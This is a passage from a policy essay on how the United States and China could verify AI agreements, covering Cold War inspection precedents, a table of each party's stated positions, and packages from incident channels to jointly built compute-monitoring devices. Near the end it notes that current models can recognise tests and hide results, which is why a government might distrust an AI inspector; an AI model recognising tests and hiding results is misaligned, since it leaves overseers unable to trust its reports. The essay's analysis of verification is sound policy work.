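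The terms also made acceptance easier. Soviet officers could inspect American bases in return, and the limits in the table kept inspectors from seeing the most sensitive work. Earlier experience also helped, since American scientists from a private group had set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site in July 1986, two years before the governments' joint experiment. That experiment addressed a 1974 treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. The United States had not ratified the treaty, partly because it doubted that it could measure Soviet tests accurately. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

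Gorbachev announced in January 1986 that the Soviet Union would accept on-site inspection as part of nuclear disarmament. Many Western officials took this for propaganda. His statement turned out to be a better guide to what the Soviet Union would accept than his predecessors' refusals, because he had a new reason to want an agreement and the authority to change the policy.

American demands in missile talks with the Soviet Union were a poor guide to what the United States would accept. The United States sought a right to inspect suspicious sites almost anywhere. It backed away once the Soviets showed they were ready to agree, because the same right would have let Soviet inspectors into American intelligence facilities and private defence contractors' plants.

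### Why Washington refused a biological weapons protocol

The United States reversed its position on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Negotiators began working on a protocol in 1995, and in January 1998 President Clinton called for an international inspection system to strengthen the convention. In July 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft protocol and said that amending it would not help.

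It gave two main reasons. It thought the protocol would not catch cheats, because a small laboratory can produce a weapon with the same equipment that makes vaccines. It also thought visits would expose biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. The concern about defence secrets had some basis. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the United States had secretly built a small plant capable of producing germs and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, as research into the threat.

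Industry's position seems to have mattered. American drug companies opposed routine visits, while American chemical manufacturers had helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention and supported its ratification in 1997. Still, Congress let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, so signing a treaty can also overstate what a state will accept.

Advanced chips come from a few factories, and inspectors can count them, as they counted missiles. Frontier AI research is more like drug research, where permitted and forbidden work look alike and the trade secrets are worth billions. The precedents suggest that parties could drop their objections to foreigners counting chips sooner than their objections to foreigners watching research.

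### Which statements to trust

The access a party has already given deserves the most weight in predicting what it will accept. METR's investigation at OpenAI is better evidence about OpenAI than any framework, and the inspections of China's chemical plants are better evidence about China than its speeches on sovereignty. Binding law comes next if officials use it, at least as evidence about domestic oversight.

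When a party has made statements but not acted on them, what it says about its own sites is better evidence of what it will accept than what it demands of others. A conditional promise is useful if someone could check whether the condition has been met. Admissions that go against the speaker's interest also deserve extra weight, as do matching announcements by two governments, such as those on the incident channel.

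A refusal is most useful to negotiators when it comes with a specific reason. Moscow's complaint about espionage suggested limiting what inspectors could see, and China's complaint about back doors in Nvidia's chips suggests using hardware that both sides can examine. A refusal on principle gives negotiators less guidance. It may still end if the leadership changes or an accident makes the old policy look dangerous, but neither is easy to predict.

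A government's silence about foreign inspectors is weak evidence of whether it would accept them. It may say nothing because it would refuse them, because it is saving the concession for a negotiation, or because no official has considered the question. If 70 per cent of governments willing to accept inspectors stayed silent, and 80 per cent of unwilling ones did, silence would lower a 50 per cent probability that a government is willing to about 47 per cent.

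A government's silence is stronger evidence of its position when it has been asked directly. Neither the United States nor China has yet had to answer a formal public proposal for mutual inspection of AI data centres. If one made such a proposal and the other did not reply for a year, that would be much stronger evidence of unwillingness than either government's silence so far.

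## Which combinations of mechanisms each party could accept

The United States and China could probably accept an incident channel and an exchange of test methods now, because their statements already come close to supporting both. Neither has endorsed a registry of its own chips or visits by the other's inspectors. The mechanisms they could accept today cannot verify a limit on AI development. Mechanisms that might do so need years of engineering and a change of policy by both governments, but research on them could start sooner.

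### Statements on each mechanism

Each grade in the table is based on a party's statements about checks between governments, except in the row on testing by the home state, which covers domestic oversight. A short reason follows any grade that needs explaining.

| Mechanism | United States | China | EU | UK | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Not addressed (California requires them) | Compatible: favours sharing information on risks | Endorsed: law requires a public summary of training data | Endorsed: Manchester Compact | Endorsed |
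| Incident channel | Endorsed | Endorsed | Compatible: developers already report incidents to the AI Office | Compatible | Anthropic: endorsed. Others: not addressed |
| Exchange of test methods | Endorsed: Bessent's speech | Compatible: agreed to discuss risks | Endorsed, among partners | Endorsed, among partners | Compatible: promises of common standards or cooperation |
| National technical means | Endorsed: Action Plan | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
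| Testing by the home state | Endorsed, voluntary | Endorsed, in binding rules | Endorsed, in law | Endorsed, voluntary | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI: endorsed. Other Seoul signatories: compatible |
| Testing by a rival state | Not addressed | Not addressed | Compatible: wants common global rules | Not addressed | Anthropic, OpenAI: compatible. Others: not addressed |
| Chip registry | Not addressed for chips at home | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | OpenAI: compatible. Others: not addressed |
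| Location verification | Endorsed for exported chips only | Close to refused under American control | Not addressed | Not addressed | Nvidia: endorsed if optional. OpenAI: compatible. Others: not addressed |
| On-chip control that blocks use | Not addressed | Close to refused under American control | Not addressed | Not addressed | Nvidia: refused. Others: not addressed |
| Embedded evaluator | Not addressed (a draft bill would require it) | Not addressed | Compatible | Not addressed | Anthropic: endorsed. Others: not addressed |
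| On-site inspection from abroad | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | OpenAI: endorsed in 2023. Anthropic, Google DeepMind: compatible. Others: not addressed |
| Jointly built device | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Governments have rejected very few mechanisms by name. Of the 24 grades for the United States and China, 13 are "not addressed". The table has no row for Washington's rejection of global governance because that rejection concerns who would run a mechanism.

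A government that has not stated its position can do so soon after receiving a formal offer. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that, as of September 21, 2026, Beijing had not said whether it accepted the American proposal. Five days later, both governments announced the channel. But an incident channel asks much less of a government than an inspection does, so this example is only weak evidence that either government would accept inspections.

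The parties agree most on the mechanisms that provide the least proof. All four governments and most of the companies favour some form of domestic reporting or testing. A UN brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), says that the EU, the United States and China all ask developers to report on their own systems, but that such reports do not replace external oversight.

### A rule to try the packages on

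Suppose the United States and China agree that no developer may use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a single model. The figure is only for illustration. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run at the cap would take

10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds,

or about 96 days on 300,000 chips.

A cap on compute is a crude rule, but inspectors can check it by counting operations. Scher and Thiergart use one as a stand-in, because an ideal agreement might instead require international approval of a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe. They think the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for governments to discuss such a rule in detail.

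### An incident channel with an exchange of test methods

From this package, a government could learn that something had gone wrong in the other country, if the other government chose to report it. It could also learn that the other country's tests were poor, or better than its own.

The package could not verify the cap, because it would yield much the same evidence whether or not a developer had complied. If a developer used 2 × 10²⁷ operations, twice the limit, and nothing went wrong, there would be no incident to report. Knowing how the other side tests its models would not reveal the breach. The test results would not reveal it either, because better algorithms can make a smaller training run produce an equally capable model.

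The proposed US-China AI risk notification mechanism has fairly good prospects as a way of handling emergencies. Bessent has said that Washington wants more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). China has called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). These descriptions differ in emphasis but are compatible.

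In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says that the US-China alert channel does not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to accept that they share some vulnerabilities. He suggests that they name points of contact, classify incidents by type and agree on emergency procedures. Earlier channels have not always worked. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

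Lim and Kok also quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who thinks the two governments could easily set up the channel but doubts that they will use it effectively. He points out that companies have no part in it. This is a serious gap, because a developer will often learn of an incident before its government does. Each government could close the gap domestically by requiring developers to report incidents quickly, as the EU already does.

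Secrecy is the objection most likely to limit the package. The US government has classified its benchmark for cyber abilities. Tests of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons also involve sensitive information, which a partner could leak or misuse. Officials might respond by exchanging only general principles. The dialogue would continue, but neither side would learn much.

A second difficulty is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. On September 8 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, and China called the accusation groundless. Thorough testing, like distillation, involves asking a model many questions. American developers would therefore be wary of Chinese testers even if the testers never saw the model's weights.

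Both difficulties are smaller if the two sides run their tests on open-weight models. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that two rival companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, nearly agreed to a more ambitious arrangement earlier in 2026, in which each would stress-test the other's public models.

### National testing with chip registries and satellites

In this package, each government tests its own developers for the same dangers and shares the results with the other. Each also declares its advanced chips and uses national technical means to look for any the other has not declared.

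The package could detect a large undeclared data centre. The 300,000 chips in the example would draw roughly 300 megawatts, far above the 10 megawatts at which satellites can reliably detect a site. A party trying to hide the chips could spread them over more than 30 smaller sites, though this has so far made training less efficient. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford-led report, deliberately assumes that this loss of efficiency will almost disappear, so small data centres will need checking too.

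The larger problem is the chips that a country does declare. Suppose it registers a million H100s. In a year they could perform

10⁶ × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations,

which is about 13 times the cap. The registry could be perfectly honest and a developer could still break the rule on registered chips. A list of chips shows what a country could do, and the cap concerns what it did. The package would suit a different rule much better, such as a limit on the number of chips in each country or on how fast that number grows.

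Sharing test results would also favour the United States. Most leading Chinese models have open weights, so American testers can repeat a Chinese test to check the result. The leading American models are closed, so Beijing would have to trust the results Washington reports. China could reasonably ask for some access in return, but that would raise the worry about distillation again.

All four governments have endorsed testing by the home state. But China would have to add tests for catastrophic dangers, and the EU would need a way to share results without revealing business secrets. No government has endorsed a registry that includes its own chips.

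The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants the United States to build part of this package by itself. It recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security keep a registry of AI chips, based on what American chipmakers know about their customers. It also wants intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of compute and how they use it, much as they track nuclear material. IFP expects that intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking if governments needed a deal before better technology was ready.

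American export controls would probably block this package, because China's list could expose smuggled chips. The two sides kept export controls out of the September talks, and a chip registry would bring the issue back into the negotiations.

Each side could start more modestly by declaring only its data centres above 10 megawatts, and not which chips they contain. Satellites can already find those sites, so the declaration would reveal little. It would not help anyone find hidden chips, but each government would learn whether the other's list matched what it could see for itself.

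### Jointly built devices with inspection

The most intrusive package puts devices that both sides have designed into the data centres of both countries, and lets inspectors confirm that nobody has bypassed them. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes how such a system could check computations without handing over the data. In simplified form, it would work like this:

1. Engineers from both countries build a simple device, using older chipmaking technology, that watches the traffic between AI chips.
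2. As the chips work, the device produces a "cryptographic commitment", a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The operator cannot later substitute different data without the mismatch showing.
3. The two countries build and guard a neutral data centre, from which neither can remove the other's secrets.
4. The verifier picks some of the commitments. The operator brings the matching data to the neutral data centre, which confirms that the data is genuine and runs the verifier's tests on it.
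5. The verifier receives only the answer, such as whether the work broke the rule.
6. Inspectors examine the hardware at the start, and continuous monitoring then guards against tampering.

Another version would use the confidential computing functions in some existing AI chips to produce the commitments. It could start sooner where suitable chips are already installed, but both countries would have to trust the chipmaker. The two versions could run together so that a flaw in one would not defeat the whole system.

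*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets out a similar design, which also uses devices that tap the network and checks random samples in rooms with no outside connection. Its records would show which hardware processed each step of a model's work and when, and could help a verifier tell training from answering users.

This package might verify the cap. Suppose the country with a million declared chips secretly uses 2 × 10²⁷ operations on one model over a year, twice the limit. That is about 16 per cent of everything its chips could do. If the verifier samples the year's records at 30 random points, the chance that none falls within the forbidden run is

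0.84³⁰ ≈ 0.005, or about half of 1 per cent.

A single sample would show only that some chips were training a model, which may be lawful. To find the total number of operations, the verifier would have to connect the samples. Each stage of training starts from the weights that the previous stage produced, so the verifier could use a chain of digital fingerprints to trace the run back and add up its operations.

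This works only if the devices cover nearly all the relevant chips. A state with a large hidden cluster could pass every check at its declared sites, so the package still needs a registry and national technical means. The cap would also weaken over time, because better algorithms get more capability from each operation.

The Oxford report estimates that verifying rules on what data centres compute could become possible "within a few years", given serious effort. Its summary rates such rules as not verifiable today but verifiable after five years of that effort. Designing and installing separate devices might take as little as several months. Adding new functions to AI chips would take several years, because the new chips would have to be designed and produced, and then replace much of the existing stock.

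The estimate holds only if governments decide to do the work, and it does not cover everything presidents have discussed. The report predicts that the ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons will still be limited after five years. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described in November would therefore remain very hard to check.

No government has commented on this package. The United States refuses to accept a global authority, so it could accept only a version that the two governments ran themselves.

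When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this kind of doubt the "assurance dilemma". Reliable verification would answer Vance's stated doubt, but not the administration's broader objection to anything that slows American companies while they are ahead.

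The objection most likely to stop the package is that devices and inspectors would enter data centres that are also used for secret work. The Oxford report suggests that states prepare by keeping AI facilities away from military equipment. It also proposes research on data centres built inside containers, which inspectors could examine before an army moved them to an undisclosed place. This would keep the location secret, but somebody would still have to monitor the container after the move.

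### The draft agreement to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines most of these mechanisms in one draft treaty. The institute believes that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

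A coalition led by the United States and China would find existing chips, gather them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. It would also ban some research on AI algorithms and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. People could keep using current models.

The draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and DeepSeek's R1 model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have exceeded it. A limit this strict is also harder to verify, because a violation can be small. About 1,000 H100s could reach it in 29 days using roughly 1 megawatt, well below what satellites can reliably detect. The draft therefore has to bring chips under supervision almost everywhere, whereas the illustrative cap of 10²⁷ FLOP mainly requires control of very large clusters.

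Scher and colleagues concede that under the treaty the United States would give up its lead, sensitive information could leak, and industry would face costs. They think the treaty is worth these drawbacks because a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous. They also accept that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and they propose introducing it in stages.

The draft treaty conflicts with the main principle of each leading power. Washington wants to keep its lead, and Beijing says all countries should have an equal part in making the rules. At first, the treaty's governing council would have only two members, the United States and China. China would gain considerable power but would have trouble defending the arrangement to the developing countries it has courted. The treaty also includes export controls on chips, which Beijing has long opposed, though it might be less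 opposed to controls it helped run.

The draft is far from anything either government has said, so it is not very useful as a negotiating text. It is more useful for judging how much verification a strict limit requires. Anyone who supports halting AI development but rejects chip tracking and inspection would have to explain how else to verify the halt.

### False confidence and exposed secrets

Weak packages may do harm by making people feel safer than they are. A government could cite shared test results as proof that its rival was behaving well, and then spend less on intelligence or its own defences. The risk is greatest for national testing with a registry. It would look like verification and regularly produce documents, but if an agreement capped training compute, it could miss a violation on declared chips. An incident channel is less likely to mislead anyone, because nobody expects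 it to prove compliance.

One reply is to agree only to rules that the available mechanisms can check. Two governments that have only a registry and satellites can promise to declare their chips or data centres, and leave limits on training for later. They can also say publicly what their checks would miss. This is a good answer in principle, but politicians like to present agreements as stronger than they are. News reports described Trump and Xi's "minimum guardrails" as an agreement even though they had no definition.

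Stronger packages may reveal secrets along with the evidence needed to prove compliance. Lawfare suggests privacy-preserving computation to address this. One party runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other only the result and proof that it used the right program and data. An American verifier could then learn that a Chinese training run was below the cap without seeing the model's design.

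IFP describes another method, in which an AI system trusted by both sides would inspect sensitive records, report only whether someone had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory. Getting both sides to trust the same AI would be difficult. Current models can recognise tests and hide results, so a government would have good reason to hesitate to use one as an inspector.

These techniques protect the data inside a computer fairly well, but they don't hide where the computer is, how much power it uses or what inspectors see on their way to it. Their security against a determined state is also uncertain, and the Oxford report accepts that no real system will protect privacy perfectly. With advice from engineers, governments would have to decide how much exposure they could tolerate in return for a given level of confidence.

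### Research before any limits

Neither government has to accept a limit on AI to study how one could be verified. Such research is probably the most promising way to narrow the gap between the packages, because it commits governments to little and improves the options they could later agree to.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four ways such work could itself be dangerous. Joint research could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, reveal secrets about sensitive technology, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a back door in something the two build together.

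They conclude that research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be especially suitable for rivals. Work on a tamper-proof enclosure, for instance, need not make any model more capable. Officials in the current dialogue have talked mainly about exchanging tests, some of which involve national security secrets. Studying verification might be safer. Jointly built devices could still contain back doors, so each side would need to examine the other's work.

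Such sharing has precedents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and both countries benefited from fewer accidents. American and Chinese researchers already write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries.

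A November 2026 paper by Shih and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and European authors, examines how the United States and China could turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims. An example would be "No model trained here used more than 10²⁷ operations."

The paper treats oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. A system for checking the cap could use all three, with inspectors providing oversight, re-run calculations providing proof, and network devices forming part of the infrastructure. The paper also discusses how to do research on verification that both countries would trust. It presents its mechanisms as options at different stages of development that still need testing and discussion with governments and industry. Specialists from both countries wrote the paper in shared terms, though they do not speak for their governments.

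IFP makes the most detailed recommendations to the US government. It wants Washington to use the dialogue with China for two tasks:

- Develop common guidelines for managing the risks of AI that automates AI research.
- Begin discussing which verification technologies each side would use and in what settings, such as checks by the two governments or by a third party.

IFP proposes that CAISI and the AI industry lead a domestic consortium to develop the technology. The consortium would run prize competitions and build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify. In the most ambitious competition, teams would receive real computing clusters, make mock agreements with one another, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching a cheat. This would test the devices against people with a strong reason to defeat them. IFP also wants national AI institutes, including those in the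 EU and Britain, to work on verification with countries outside their network, such as China.

IFP cites an optimistic count of barely 50 people worldwide working on the technical side of AI verification. If that is roughly right, modest funding could make a real difference, and the forecast of "a few years" depends on an effort that has hardly begun.

IFP's call for tighter export controls is in tension with its call for verification research. It estimates that policy could extend the American lead over China from about eight months to more than two years, and argues that a longer lead would give the United States time to manage risks and more influence in negotiations. But Beijing might see verification as another way to hold China back, and refuse to take part in the research. The export controls and the research could still proceed together, but the research would be easier to defend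 in China if Chinese engineers had an equal part in designing it.

Verification tools create some pressure to accept limits, because they remove the convenient excuse that compliance could never be checked. But a government without them has fewer choices in an emergency. IFP warns that if officials cannot verify narrow limits on the most dangerous work, "pacing" could come to mean a general pause, enforced by large-scale inspections or by shutting down data centres. Wagman prefers a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would restrict developers only when the danger appeared. The brakes and the means of checking that both sides had applied them would have to be ready by then.

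A joint trial could be fairly small. IFP estimates that one rack-sized AI system costs more than $3 million and that an ideal cluster for prototypes would cost tens of millions. The two countries could use Nvidia's H200, which Chinese companies can buy under licence, to avoid showing each other their newest hardware. They would also need some Huawei chips to make sure the devices worked with both countries' hardware.
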